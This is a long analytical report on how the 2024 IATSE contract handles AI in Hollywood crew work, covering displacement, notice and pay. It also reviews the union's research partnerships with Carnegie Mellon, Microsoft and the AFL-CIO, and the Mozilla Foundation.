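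Local 729's clause defines a technological change as the introduction of new or modified equipment that directly changes the number of employees, materially changes a job description, or calls for substantially different skills. The studio has an "unrestricted right" to make such a change, but must give the union at least 30 days' written notice. If the change permanently displaces a worker, the studio must try to retrain her, at its own expense, for an available job that she is qualified to learn.

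If the studio doesn't offer a displaced worker retraining or another job, it owes her displacement pay in addition to any severance pay. She gets one week's pay after one or two qualifying years, two weeks after four, three weeks after five to nine, and ten weeks after twenty or more. She must apply within 30 days, and once she accepts the money, the studio no longer has to treat her as part of its pool of experienced workers.

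A qualifying year is one in which she worked at least 200 days for the same studio. That is 40 five-day weeks, so the rule suits a painter on a studio lot much better than a freelancer. An illustrator who spends five months of every year at Disney and five at Universal has steady work but never completes a qualifying year at either.

The clause also lets either side request a new pay rate when technology changes a job substantially. If they don't agree within 30 days, either can start a grievance that may end in arbitration. The new rate may be higher or lower. An increase applies from the day the employee began the changed work, but a cut can't apply to work already done.

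None of these duties applies to experiments. Under Local 729's contract, an experiment ends when the engineers who developed the equipment stop supervising the workers who operate it. The AI sideletter also allows studios to test AI systems in real working conditions "on a temporary basis", but it sets no such end point and no maximum length. It isn't clear whether the older rule still applies. A studio might use an image generator throughout a ten-month production and call it an experiment, and the union would have to argue that ten months is not temporary.

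### When a production hires one illustrator fewer

Suppose a studio employed three illustrators on one film and budgets for three on the sequel. After two start work, the studio tells one to use an image generator, and she produces pictures so quickly that the studio never hires the third.

The contract settles most questions about the crew member's own position. The image generator counts as an AI system, and she has no right to refuse to use it. She can ask for a consultation, but the studio may decline if the schedule is too tight. She keeps her union pay and benefits while she writes prompts, and the studio must defend her if someone sues over the images, as long as she has followed its policies.

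Her pay rate is less certain. The union could request a new rate on the grounds that writing prompts takes different skills from drawing. But the studio could also request one, and might quote Phil Saunders, a concept designer with more than 30 years' experience who worked on Iron Man's suits for Marvel. He told TheWrap that his 11-year-old "can type in a prompt as well as I could". Saunders meant that the union's training programmes would be of little use, but a studio could use his remark to argue for lower pay.

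The third illustrator's case is harder because the contract doesn't settle whether a studio can displace somebody it never hired. The phrase "covered employee" suggests a person who already has a job, but in an industry of short engagements, the ban would achieve very little if it protected only people on the payroll at the time. Her chances depend heavily on her history with the studio, as the following readings of the text indicate. No published arbitration decision seems to have tested these readings.

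| Situation of the third illustrator | Claim under the ban on displacing prompts | Retraining or displacement pay |
|---|---|---|
| Laid off during the sequel, with a qualifying year at the studio | Strong | Yes, if the displacement is permanent |
| Laid off during the sequel, without a qualifying year | Strong | No |
| Worked on the first film, not called back | Unclear | Unclear, and only with a qualifying year |
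| Never worked for the studio | Weak | No |

Even in the strong cases, the union would have to prove that the required prompts caused the job loss. The studio might reply that it had cut the budget or dropped several scenes. The union would have good evidence if the studio had budgeted for three illustrators and then ordered the use of the generator, and one of the three jobs had then disappeared, but the studio holds most of those records.

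The studio should also have given 30 days' notice if the generator was going to change the number of employees. It could respond that it hadn't known this in advance or was only experimenting. Calling the project an experiment would release the studio from the duties to give notice, retrain people and pay for displacement, but Article L's ban on prompts that displace employees would still apply.

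If the union won, the arbitrator could presumably award the third illustrator her lost wages, but it is doubtful that the arbitrator could make the studio hire her. Arbitrators often reinstate workers after an unfair dismissal, but the studio might argue that an order to hire someone is an injunction of the kind Article L rules out. Either way, the studio would keep the generator. It could then budget for only two illustrators on the next film, and the union would no longer have a missing third post to cite.

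### The argument over the contract's strength

Ivy Kagan Bierman, who chairs the entertainment labour practice at the law firm Loeb & Loeb, praised the ban on requiring prompts that displace employees while the deal was still awaiting ratification. She told IndieWire that the union had protected employees both from producers and from colleagues whose use of the technology might displace them, and she thought the negotiators had considered the problem "at a deeper level". She is right about colleagues, since a crew member whose studio orders her to automate a colleague's job has a contractual reason to object. But she overstates the protection from producers, because the studios promised only not to require certain prompts, which is less than promising not to displace employees with AI.

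Saunders considered the ban unenforceable because the Art Directors Guild has no minimum staffing rules. If two illustrators do in three weeks what used to take ten illustrators three months, he argued, the union has no basis for a complaint. In his example, the work shrinks from about 130 person-weeks to six, and the studio can avoid dismissing anyone by hiring fewer people to start with.

Duke University has also pointed to minimum staffing, which the screenwriters won in 2023, and argues that IATSE must make a production with AI as expensive as one without it. A minimum would make the case of the third illustrator easier, because the union would only need to count illustrators. But a minimum would be hard to write for dozens of crafts and for films of very different sizes. If it required more workers than there was work for, it might encourage studios to shoot elsewhere.

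Even a staffing rule might not help Thomas Moore, who has worked in Hollywood for more than forty years, mostly editing network television. He usually takes about a week and a half to assemble the first cut of an episode, then two or three weeks to revise it. If AI made the first cut, he told The New York Times, editors could lose a third of their working days. The number of editors might stay the same, so the ban on prompts that displace employees might not apply. The notice rule covers changes in the number of employees, not in their days of work.

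Christopher Glass, a production designer, objected that the contract didn't need to say members must use AI if a studio chooses. He pointed out that "the writers don't have that provision", according to the same article, which Artdaily republished as *Will AI upend white collar work*. An IATSE spokesperson replied that employment depended on many economic factors besides AI, and that the regular meetings with studios would be a way to develop policy further.

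That reply doesn't address Glass's complaint. A better one is that the sentence on mandatory use changed little for Local 729's members, because the local had already accepted the studios' unrestricted right to introduce new technology in 2018. Employers can also generally tell workers which tools to use unless a contract prevents it. Removing the sentence would have improved the contract's tone, but Glass would have needed a right of refusal to change the outcome.

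Cathy Repola, then head of the Editors Guild, told members that they lacked the writers' leverage. If every crew member refused to use AI, she said, studios would stop making their productions in the United States. IATSE president Matthew Loeb advised members to "make ourselves the experts" when AI reached their crafts, so that the union would keep its hold on the work. Computer-generated effects offer a precedent. A largely non-union workforce grew up around them, and IATSE has only recently begun to organize it.

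It is impossible to tell whether the negotiators could have obtained more. The union had taken outside advice before the talks, including from Carnegie Mellon University. Three people familiar with the preparations told TheWrap that the locals' AI task forces had proposed terms like the writers', but none knew when the proposals had disappeared. Zach Berger, a creature designer who served on the Art Directors Guild's task force, found none of the task force's work in the deal. The studios may have rejected those terms, or the union may have dropped them in exchange for pay, pensions and safety rules. Members approved the deal during a slump, when they had little desire to strike.

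Another disagreement was over who may operate an AI system. A union insider told TheWrap that "employee" means a member of the local whose work is involved, so only someone from the Art Directors Guild could use a generator for concept design. The union bases this reading on recorded conversations from the negotiations. Saunders replied that "if it's not in the language, it doesn't exist", and expected producers to design much of a film themselves before hiring an art department.

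When a contract's wording is ambiguous, arbitrators consider what negotiators told each other, so the union's position has some merit. However, Article L leaves the scope of the union's coverage unchanged. If a director could in 2023 make rough sketches before hiring an illustrator, he can probably make them with an image generator now, and they will look more finished.

### What the Editors Guild is collecting

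Little is known about how the rules have worked since. The clearest sign of activity is a form on the Editors Guild's *Emerging Technologies* page, which the guild asks members to use to report every AI system or other new tool the first time they use it on each project. Examples include ElevenLabs for temporary dialogue, Midjourney for storyboards, Runway for placeholder shots and Suno for temporary music.

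Members may leave out their names. They must give their department and the tools they used, but the form doesn't mark the production title or the employer as required. Anonymity should produce more reports, particularly from freelancers worried about their next job. But some reports will be useless for a grievance because they won't name the studio or the show.

The guild also asks about "scope creep", in which an employer uses new technology to give someone work that another department would normally do. A picture editor, for example, might report that she now generates temporary dialogue that the sound department used to provide. The form has no questions about hours, crew size or people the production decided not to hire, so it can show where AI is being used but not how much work it has removed. Because reporting is voluntary, more reports might mean only that more members had heard of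 the page.

The guild's advice to members fills one of the gaps in Article L by defining a prompt as any input from a user, in any format, that is meant to direct or influence an AI system's response. This includes reference pictures, voice samples and notes on clips, as well as typed instructions. The studios haven't necessarily accepted this definition, but it would close a loophole.

The guild also interprets the ban on prompts that displace workers as a rule about boundaries between jobs. It cites the ban in telling members that an employer cannot use an AI tool to make them do another classification's work. This is probably the easiest kind of case to prove, because the union can identify both the work and the people who used to do it. The guild is less encouraging about refusing to use AI tools. It tells members that employers have the right to use new technologies and that members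 can ask for a consultation if time allows.

### The same AI terms at Apple

Visual effects workers at Apple's studio began organizing in June 2024, a few weeks before IATSE's members voted on the Basic Agreement. Apple declined to recognize the union voluntarily. In the election that August, all 12 people who voted chose to join IATSE. Lang reported that the workers got their first contract in the autumn of 2026 and that it includes the Basic Agreement's AI protections.

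Loeb described the contract as having "enforceable standards" and protections for a time of technological change, according to Labor Heritage Foundation's *Apple Studios Visual Effects Workers Secure First IATSE Contract* (2026). That is a real gain for workers who had no union contract. But they seem to have gained no AI terms beyond those that illustrators had criticized two years earlier, even though their field is among the most exposed to AI. Brandon Jarratt of the Animation Guild had warned in 2024 about pattern bargaining, in which one contract sets the precedent for the next, and the Apple contract is a clear example of it.

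The terms may also fit these workers less well. Article L lets studios continue their historical use of digital technologies and mentions visual effects by name. An Apple manager could argue that a new tool for removing objects from a shot is just the latest version of software the team has used for years. A costume designer given an image generator would be unlikely to face that argument.

Public accounts of the contract don't make clear whether it also includes the sideletter, which provides 30 days' notice and displacement pay. They do state that annual increases in minimum pay will match those in the Basic Agreement, but they include no similar statement about AI. If IATSE wins better AI terms from the major studios in 2027, the Apple workers may therefore have to negotiate for them separately.

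Others will soon face the same choice between copying Article L and trying to improve on it. Ray (2026) reports in *‘Star Wars’ On-Set Visual Effects Workers Unionize With IATSE* that visual effects workers on several *Star Wars* productions joined IATSE in July and prepared to negotiate with their employer. A small unit has little bargaining power, but it might persuade one employer to accept a clearer definition of displacement, which IATSE could then present to other employers.

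### Preparing for the 2027 negotiations

The Basic Agreement expires on 31 July 2027, and IATSE does not appear to have published any AI proposals for the next agreement. The Editors Guild is using its members' reports to prepare. Arnold is due to take part in the union's contract negotiations, as she did in 2024. The union can also study the contracts that writers and actors negotiated in 2026.

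The contract of the Hollywood drivers' union, Teamsters Local 399, expires on the same day, according to the DGA. If the two unions coordinated, they would have more leverage than IATSE alone, since a production needs drivers as well as crews. The continuing loss of film jobs would weaken their position, because members who are short of work can't easily afford a strike and studios making fewer films can wait longer.

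Article L has no expiry clause of its own, unlike the preceding article, which covers payments for streaming and other new media. In that article, the negotiators acknowledged that conditions were changing rapidly, and agreed that its terms would lapse with the contract and that the two sides would meet at least 60 days beforehand. They agreed to no such meeting on AI, which has changed much faster. In 2027 the union will probably have to bargain for each improvement to Article L, starting from a text that lets studios require the use of any AI system.

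Minimum staffing and a right of refusal would be expensive for the studios, so IATSE might do better to start with the gaps in the contract. It could propose that displacement includes leaving a budgeted post empty because of AI, or that an experiment ends after 60 days. It could also ask for permission to tell affected members about a new system before it reaches them. The studios would have reasons to resist each of these changes, although none of the changes would prevent them from using AI.

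### What public research could add to confidential briefings

Because the quarterly briefings are confidential, the union representatives who know most about the studios' plans may not be free to share them with Mozilla's researchers. If Arnold attends, she will have to keep what she learns separate from any research she helps to direct. Otherwise a studio could accuse the union of breaking its agreement and disclose less at the next meeting.

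Researchers could instead start from crew members' reports of what they see at work. The confidentiality agreements that representatives sign for the briefings would not cover these reports, but many productions have their own confidentiality rules, so the partners would need legal advice on what members may disclose. Mozilla could help extend the Editors Guild's form to other crafts, with questions about crew sizes, days of work and how long an "experiment" has lasted. It could also publish totals for a whole craft, so that nobody could identify the worker or production behind a report.

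Published findings would be useful in the contract's twice-yearly industry meetings, which are limited to information that is already public. If studios publish little, participants have little to discuss. A report could go on the agenda if it showed, for example, that half of a sample of productions had used image generators and had hired fewer illustrators than similar productions that hadn't. Studios that rejected the findings would have to dispute them in front of the union or offer better figures.

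Research could also supply the comparison missing from the illustrator's case. To show that a production hired one illustrator too few, the union needs to know how many a film of that size normally employs. Records from before a studio adopted a generator would be the most persuasive, but the opportunity to collect them is disappearing. Once most films have been made with the new tools, hiring two illustrators will seem normal.

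## IATSE's earlier partners on AI: Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft

IATSE had already promised research of this kind. In May 2023 Matthew Loeb announced a Commission on Artificial Intelligence, made up of members from across the union and experts from universities and the technology industry. The commission was to present its findings and recommendations to the union's executive board at the end of July, according to IATSE (2023). Its report doesn't appear to be public. On 5 July the union released eight principles on AI, including commitments to do research and to work with outside partners.

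### What the union wanted in 2023

IATSE pledged in its *Core Principles for Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technology* (2023) to "urgently identify" the crafts and locals most at risk in the immediate future. It also wanted definitions of AI clear enough to enforce in laws and contracts. More than three years later, no list of the most exposed crafts seems to be public, so Mozilla's researchers could start by compiling one.

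The partners IATSE named in 2023 were all labor or creators' rights groups, and none of them builds software. They included the Copyright Alliance, the British crew union BECTU and the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, the union federation's own body for technology issues. The institute had links to both of IATSE's next partners, Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft.

IATSE also promised to lobby for fair pay when AI developers train systems on entertainment workers' output. Crew members don't own the copyright in the films they work on, but Vanessa Holtgrewe's *Written Statement* (2023), which she gave to a Senate forum on the union's behalf, explains how they benefit from licensing. When a copyright owner licenses a film, some of the money goes into the crews' health and pension plans. A developer who copies the film without a licence pays nothing, so the plans lose their share. Holtgrewe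 wanted developers to keep and disclose records of their training material, and argued that unions were the best bodies to run any collective licensing for their members.

Her argument works well against outside AI companies but less well against studios. A studio that trains a model on its own films doesn't need a licence, so no payment to the plans is due, even though the model may have been trained on work by the same designers and editors.

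The union demanded that employers disclose their use of AI even where no law requires it. The studio contract's confidential briefings partly met this demand. The principles mention privacy only briefly, but James Delhauer was more specific when he explained them to fellow members of Local 695. In *Building Solidarity*, he described employers' software that tracks workers' performance and sometimes reports problems that don't exist. Officials and union leaders had discussed such systems at a White House meeting that IATSE's political director attended. Mozilla and IATSE could usefully study this kind of monitoring.

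### Carnegie Mellon's framework

In early 2024 IATSE asked the Block Center, a Carnegie Mellon research centre on technology and society, how AI would affect its members' jobs. The centre's staff reviewed existing research and then convened faculty groups on technology, intellectual property and governance. The team met several times with the union leaders most involved in technology. According to the Block Center, it produced a framework for the union's leaders to use in bargaining, covering how AI affects members' roles.

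The project started late. IATSE (2024) reported that by the end of 2023, members and locals had submitted more than 900 proposals for the two main film and television contracts, and the union had set up a subcommittee on AI and technology to sort through those in its field. The union and the AMPTP exchanged proposals on 29 February and began negotiating on 4 March, according to IATSE's *Report of the General Executive Board Meeting* (2024). The researchers therefore had two months at most to influence the union's opening position. They had somewhat longer to influence the result, since the union planned to negotiate pensions and health care first, then each local's own demands, and then the issues shared by all the Hollywood locals.

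Carnegie Mellon University's Block Center doesn't seem to have published the framework. Its *Public Policy Reports* includes a February 2025 study of AI and copyright by two of its faculty members, but nothing on IATSE. In its account of the project, the centre mentions that the union and the studios reached an agreement, but doesn't credit the framework with any part of it.

No term of the 2024 contract can be traced to Carnegie Mellon on this evidence. The most likely candidate is the studios' promise to defend employees against copyright claims, because one faculty group studied intellectual property, but a union lawyer would probably have asked for that anyway. The framework may also have helped negotiators recognize and reject bad proposals, an effect the contract would not show.

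A less well-known project with the University of Massachusetts Amherst was better timed, starting almost six months before the talks. Delegates to IATSE's 2021 convention had called for research into pay differences between male-dominated and female-dominated crafts. The university's Labor Center held focus groups with members in September 2023 and used them to design a questionnaire for comparing jobs. Members completed it between 29 November and 13 December, and the bargaining committees used the final report to refine their proposals. The study drew on members' reports about their own jobs, while Carnegie Mellon relied on published research and meetings with union leaders.

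If the 2027 talks follow the 2024 calendar, IATSE and the studios will exchange proposals at the end of February. Mozilla would then have less than three months from the December announcement, about as little time as Carnegie Mellon had.

### Microsoft's agreement with the AFL-CIO

Microsoft and the AFL-CIO announced their agreement on 11 December 2023. The federation then had 60 member unions, including IATSE, representing 12.5 million workers. Microsoft (2023) listed three goals: to inform labour leaders and workers about AI, to bring workers' views into its development, and to support public policy on workers' skills. The company would run training sessions and workshops until 2026 and host summits where union members could meet its product developers and help design "worker-centered technology". Jillian Arnold used much the same phrase about the Mozilla partnership three years later.

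The agreement also included a neutrality framework, under which Microsoft would not campaign against a union when its employees considered joining one. The framework extended terms that the Communications Workers of America (CWA) had negotiated for video game workers at Activision and ZeniMax. *Microsoft and Labor Unions Form 'Historic' Alliance on AI* (Davalos and Eidelson, 2023) describes the framework as a template, so a union organizing at Microsoft may still have had to settle the details.

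Microsoft had its own reasons to make this promise. It had started to change its approach to unions while seeking regulators' approval to buy Activision Blizzard for $68.7 billion, according to GeekWire's *Unions finally get a foot in the door at Microsoft*. Good relations with labour also helped it look better than Amazon to sympathetic politicians. The promise can still be worth something despite these motives, but Microsoft needed the approval only once and already had it when it signed.

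IATSE considered itself a party to the agreement because it belongs to the federation. In IATSE's *Tech Meets Labor*, Loeb called the partnership encouraging and said the union looked forward to taking part. Ben Speight, an organizer for IATSE and the Animation Guild, pointed out that Microsoft and its subsidiaries increasingly produce entertainment, and he expected IATSE to organize their workers.

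The CWA had started organizing in Microsoft's game studios before IATSE, however, and the two unions were soon in dispute. In March 2024 Loeb told IATSE's board that charges were pending under the AFL-CIO's constitution over the CWA's part in organizing game workers, which IATSE alleged had damaged its reputation. Workinman Interactive, the first American game studio to organize with IATSE, didn't belong to Microsoft. There is no public sign that IATSE has used the neutrality terms to organize anyone.

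In welcoming the agreement, IATSE also didn't mention pay for training data, which the agreement omits. The union and Microsoft, then the principal backer of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, had opposing interests on that subject. Twelve days before welcoming the agreement, Holtgrewe had told senators that AI was the next frontier of large-scale online piracy. IATSE wrote that many of the agreement's aims echoed its own principles, and cited education, policy work and feedback from workers.

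### What Microsoft had delivered by 2026

Training is the easiest result to document. North America's Building Trades Unions, an alliance of construction unions that represents more than three million people, worked with Microsoft to train 1,500 instructors in its apprenticeship centres. The instructors helped design the curriculum. Microsoft (2026) announced that the partners added free online courses for apprentices and experienced workers in April 2026. Neither partner reported how many people had finished a course or what they did differently afterwards.

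In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) announced a larger programme, the National Academy for AI Instruction, which aims to train 400,000 teachers over five years. Microsoft's *Putting AI to work with the building trades* (2026) presents both programmes as part of a pattern that began with the 2023 agreement. The unions might have obtained them without that agreement, since AFT president Randi Weingarten had already met Microsoft president Brad Smith in 2023 to discuss a partnership.

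Film crews seem to have gained little from the federation's agreement with Microsoft. By July 2023, five months before the federation signed it, IATSE had compiled its own set of AI courses on LinkedIn Learning, a training site that Microsoft owns. Members could already take those courses with free accounts from IATSE's training fund.

There is little evidence that workers influenced Microsoft's products. Leaders of entertainment and theatrical unions joined those of nurses, teachers and electricians at a two-day summit at the company's headquarters in 2024, but the organizers didn't admit the press or the public. When GeekWire asked how feedback would change AI products, Smith cited work with the AFT on automating basic tasks for teachers, such as turning Word documents into PowerPoint presentations. That would save teachers some time, but it falls far short of designing technology together.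 Microsoft doesn't appear to have published a list of the unions' requests or of any changes it made in response.

There is also no obvious joint achievement in public policy. The AFL-CIO's Technology Institute has since worked on proposals for federal law with a think tank and two other groups. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, which is part of that work, does not list Microsoft among the partners.

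The strongest commitments came from separate negotiations, because a union can enforce a contract. People's World's *Early victory on the AI front* reports that 376 CWA members at ZeniMax won a tentative agreement in the week of the 2023 announcement on how the company would adopt AI, including six principles for its use. In September 2026, Microsoft also agreed to a standard on AI in schools with the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and its New York City affiliate. The AFT's *AFT, UFT and Microsoft Announce 'National AI Safety & Privacy Standard'* (2026) describes the protections as legally enforceable and the result of months of intense negotiations.

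The standard prevents Microsoft from training its AI models on students' and teachers' data, which resembles what IATSE wants for crews. But World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) reports that it expires after two years, requires school districts to ask for its protections, and excludes general products such as Microsoft 365 and Copilot. That outlet opposes the union's leadership on principle and may have read the terms uncharitably. If it is right about the exclusions, the deal would not cover the software many schools use most. Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI, AFT and Microsoft Reach* (2026) reported that Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, praised the unions but argued that Congress and the states should have acted first.

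### Money, questions and enforcement

| | Carnegie Mellon, 2024 | Microsoft and the AFL-CIO, from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Not disclosed | Microsoft supplied the training and hosted the summits |
| Who set the questions | IATSE, with the faculty | Microsoft and the federation |
| What they published | A short account of the project | A joint announcement and some training courses |
| What a union could enforce | Nothing, since it was advice | Perhaps the neutrality terms |

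IATSE had much more control over the Carnegie Mellon project than over the Microsoft partnership. It could use the Carnegie Mellon project to ask about its own crafts, and it could keep the answers from the studios. The Microsoft partnership included 60 unions, so a costume designer's concerns had to compete with those of nurses and electricians.

American unions file an annual financial report with the Department of Labor that itemizes their larger payments. If IATSE paid Carnegie Mellon a substantial fee, it should appear in the union's 362-page report for the year to April 2024 or in the next one. Any substantial payment between IATSE and Mozilla would eventually appear in these reports too.

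Secrecy was easier to justify in the Carnegie Mellon partnership because IATSE was about to bargain with the studios. After members ratified the contract, the union could have released the parts of the advice that no longer mattered in negotiations. Members could then have judged whether the advice was good and whether their leaders had followed it.

The full terms of the Microsoft agreement were also secret, which made it harder for workers to hold the company to them. Philip Freeman, then a research trainee at the European Trade Union Institute, noted that it was not a collective agreement and didn't seem to be any other kind of binding contract. In Social Europe's *AFL-CIO/Microsoft AI partnership*, he concluded that it would depend entirely on Microsoft's goodwill, so unions couldn't be sure that the company would give them good information or take their feedback seriously. He may have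 been too pessimistic about neutrality, since GeekWire found that the company had upheld and expanded its commitments to unions by the time of the summit. But the public record gives little reason to think he was wrong about feedback.

### Whether to take an AI company's help

A union that wants to change an AI product has good reason to talk to the company that makes it. Microsoft's developers know what they plan to release and can alter it, whereas a university can only study a tool from outside. As a large employer, Microsoft could also offer neutrality, and it can pay for training on a scale few unions could afford. Weingarten approached the companies herself. Route Fifty's *Will new AI academy help teachers or just improve tech's bottom line?* (2025) reported that she said the question was whether teachers would be "chasing" AI or trying to harness it.

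The drawback is that the teachers' academy depends on its sponsors for its five-year budget of $23 million. Microsoft is contributing $12.5 million, OpenAI $10 million in money and technical resources, and the AI company Anthropic $500,000. That comes to about $58 for each teacher the academy hopes to train, a low price for introducing a product to someone who may use it for decades. Weingarten sought OpenAI's support partly so that training sessions could use any company's tools, according to Fortune's *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training* (2025). Having several sponsors makes the academy less dependent on Microsoft, but all three sell AI, so the academy would find it awkward to advise a school not to buy any.

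The World Socialist Web Site goes further and argues that Microsoft aims to bind a generation of teachers and students to its products, but it doesn't show that training led any school to buy more of them. The AFT also got the company that funds its academy to agree to limits on the use of data, so taking the money evidently didn't stop the union from negotiating. It is harder to know what the union might have demanded, or said in public, without the funding.

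Film crews have more to lose from such an arrangement. They want AI developers to pay for training data, and a developer that funded their union's research would have an interest in keeping that subject off the agenda. Mozilla has less of a conflict because it doesn't sell the leading AI systems, although its own funding and interests deserve the same scrutiny. Freeman advised unions to develop their own technical expertise, whatever partners they choose. IATSE took a step toward this by appointing Arnold, but one officer can't examine every tool crews encounter.

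## The Mozilla Foundation's work with Los Angeles creatives, 2025–2026

The Mozilla Foundation can give Arnold some of the technical help she needs, but it was still fairly new to Hollywood when it partnered with IATSE. Its main project there began in the spring of 2025 with workshops on creativity and AI, which led to a list of design rules, a small magazine and a symposium on copyright. Mozilla aimed all of these at "creatives", a group that includes few film crew members.

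### The assemblies of 2025

Mozilla ran the workshops, called the Imaginative Intelligences assemblies, with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank. The institute's call for participants, *Imaginative Intelligences*, invited people from film, music and the "creator economy" to five sessions in April and May, each from 10 a.m. to 4 p.m. Anyone interested could apply by filling in a short form. The organizers promised to pay people for their time, and said that places were limited and that they needed "a broadly representative group". They didn't say what the group should represent or how they would choose among the applicants.

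Ninety-one people took part in the sessions, with 12 to 20 at each, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Hollywood Creatives Call for AI Redesign* (2025). They met at the Bradbury Building in downtown Los Angeles and at a historic estate in Beverly Hills. Gabriel Kahan, a Berggruen fellow, led the sessions with a method he had developed at MIT and had already tried with groups that included gang members, police officers and homeless people. Participants did listening exercises while blindfolded, held guided discussions and made physical models of their ideas.

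The organizers asked broad questions about why people create, what would change if machines did the creating, and what musicians and storytellers need to thrive. These questions suit an inquiry into values, but a costume designer worried about her next job would probably have preferred to discuss hours and pay.

Mozilla transcribed and filmed every session. Mozilla Foundation's *Imaginative Intelligences* reports 30 hours of audio and more than 60 hours of film. Mozilla would need a different approach with crews, because an assistant editor is unlikely to describe on camera how her studio uses AI. The Editors Guild lets members report new tools anonymously for this reason.

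### What the participants told Mozilla

Mozilla also surveyed the participants and reported that 97% had adopted AI, but fewer than half felt confident in their technical knowledge of the tools. Among the creatives, 63% felt unrepresented in the development of AI and the debates around it. Two-thirds of creatives and three-quarters of technologists worried about AI's impact on economic opportunity. Job displacement was the most common single worry, named by nearly a quarter of all participants.

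Mozilla's public summary doesn't include the number of respondents or the wording of the questions. Only participants took the survey, so there were at most 91 respondents. If all 91 replied, the 97% represents 88 people and the 63% represents at most 57, because some of the 91 were technologists. "Adoption" could mean anything from daily use at work to trying a chatbot a few times, and Mozilla described many of these people as experimenting.

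According to Mozilla, creatives "overwhelmingly" chose personalization when asked what AI tools lacked, but the figure was 24%, or no more than 22 people. Technologists preferred ethical labelling, at 31%. Percentages are less informative for smaller groups, and if the survey included 30 technologists, each would account for more than three percentage points.

The invitation may also have influenced the results, because the organizers complained in it of "so much technology created without artist consent or involvement", which would appeal most to people who already felt left out. The 63% is therefore a poor estimate for Hollywood as a whole. But the survey does show that unfamiliarity with AI tools can't explain the discontent. Only about three participants hadn't adopted AI, so almost everyone who felt unrepresented was already using it.

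### Hollywood's 8 Rules for AI

Mozilla and Berggruen published the results in October 2025 and credited the 91 participants as co-authors. In his preface to the Berggruen Institute's *Creativity is Collective*, Kahan imagines AI systems that are curious and playful and can recognize when a user needs a break. The report's main product, "Hollywood's 8 Rules for AI", is more practical but still very general.

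| Rule | What an AI tool should do |
|---|---|
| Build for process, not just output | Help people explore ideas instead of skipping to a finished result |
| Encourage randomness and glitchiness | Leave room for accidents and surprises |
| Keep friction in the creative flow | Include constraints that make users think |
| Protect lineage and give credit | Trace the sources of its output and acknowledge them |
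| Put human purpose at the center | Start from the user's intention |
| Make AI transparent and conversational | Show how it makes decisions and let users change them as it works |
| Value deliberate slowness and depth | Allow ideas time to develop |
| Design for the whole creative ecosystem | Reflect its likely effects on labour, culture and society from the start |

An image generator learns patterns from a huge number of pictures and normally keeps no record of which ones contributed to a new picture. To follow the rule on credit, its maker would have to record who created each training picture, keep that information attached while preparing the data, and then estimate which pictures influenced each result. The last step is the hardest, because an exact answer would require retraining the system without each picture in turn and comparing the results. That would cost far too much, so the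 maker would have to settle for approximations.

A simpler product could search a licensed library for reference pictures and use them to guide the new image. It could then list those pictures, but not everything else the generator was trained on.

Either product would need better records than the industry has. *WIPO's AIII Meeting* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that a meeting of the United Nations' intellectual property agency identified missing information about works and unreliable attribution as weaknesses in entertainment, music and the visual arts. Films are especially difficult because one frame can combine the work of a production designer, a costume designer, a camera crew and several visual effects artists. The closing credits name them all but don't link anyone to a particular frame, so a developer who traced an image to a film might still be unable to tell who lit the scene.

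Credit is also less than IATSE wants. Arnold and her colleagues have called for consent and payment, but a developer could satisfy the rule by naming a costume designer it had neither asked nor paid.

The rule on the creative ecosystem is the most relevant to crews. For example, a company that wants to sell a program for cleaning up recorded dialogue would first have to find out who does this work now, perhaps junior sound editors, and estimate how many of their hours the program would save. It should then test prototypes with them and ask how beginners would learn the craft if they no longer did the cleaning. As a result, the company might design the program to suggest corrections that an editor could accept or reject.

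After the release, the company would have to check its estimate against what happened. The program could report the hours saved on a whole production. A log of each editor's speed would be more precise, but crews object to that kind of workplace monitoring.

None of this would determine how many sound editors a studio hires. Studios would buy the program largely because it saves hours of work, and a company that told the union how many hours it saves might lose sales to a competitor that didn't.

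The rules on friction and slowness have the same commercial problem, and crews may not want them. A songwriter may value the struggle to finish a song, but an assistant editor labelling clips late at night may just want to go home. Crews also work to schedules that other people set, so a deliberately slow tool could lengthen their day without producing deeper work.

All the rules concern the design of AI tools. They don't cover staffing, pay, notice before a new system arrives or the right to refuse it, the subjects crew members argued about in 2024. Mozilla later asked the public to sign the list, which it renamed *8 Rules for AI from Creative Communities*. No studio or major AI company seems to have promised to follow it.

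### How far 91 people can speak for crews

Mozilla describes the participants as filmmakers, producers, animators, performers, musicians, composers, technologists, academics, content creators and storytellers. Only the animators clearly work below the line, and IATSE represents many animators through the Animation Guild. Some of the "filmmakers" may have been editors or camera operators. Mozilla didn't mention grips, costumers, sound editors or stagehands. Its press releases don't include numbers for any occupation, so crew workers could have been a handful of the 91 participants or a sizeable minority.

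The timetable probably kept some of them away. Three of the five sessions fell on weekdays, and a camera assistant in the middle of a shoot can't leave the set for six hours. People who controlled their own schedules or had no work at the time could attend more easily. The payment would have helped those without work.

Citizens' assemblies on climate policy are often about the same size, with 80 to 150 members, but their organizers usually choose people by lottery and balance the group by characteristics such as age and sex. Mozilla started with volunteers. IATSE could improve on this fairly easily by drawing names at random from the membership of each craft, but 91 places would still leave about three-quarters of its locals without a participant.

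A small group of volunteers can still produce good ideas, and Mozilla might not have thought of protecting slowness without them. But nobody elected them, so calling their conclusions "Hollywood's" rules is too grand. Bhorat accuses the technology industry of courting studios and stars. Mozilla's assemblies reached beyond those groups, since Mozilla Foundation (2026) later counted gig workers as well as executives among the participants, but it isn't clear that they reached many crews.

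### A zine and a symposium on copyright

In January 2026, the Mozilla Foundation released *Imagine Intel*, a zine, or small, informally published magazine, about the assemblies (Mozilla Foundation, 2026). It combined the participants' views and survey answers with collages by the Los Angeles artist Dakarai Akil. Mozilla printed 500 copies and put a free version online, hoping to help creative workers decide for themselves how to deal with AI. The zine reached a wider audience than a research report would, but its evidence came from the same 91 people.

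One of its themes was participants' view that artists were becoming curators, editors and designers of systems, and making less original work themselves. This matters to a union because if a concept artist came to spend her days choosing among generated pictures, the union could ask for a new pay rate under the older clauses on technological change. Mozilla gave no figures on how many artists had changed roles this way.

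In the zine's foreword, Nabiha Syed, the Foundation's executive director, wrote that "human imagination cannot be replaced". Even if that is true, a studio could stop hiring illustrators if it finds cheaper AI-generated pictures good enough.

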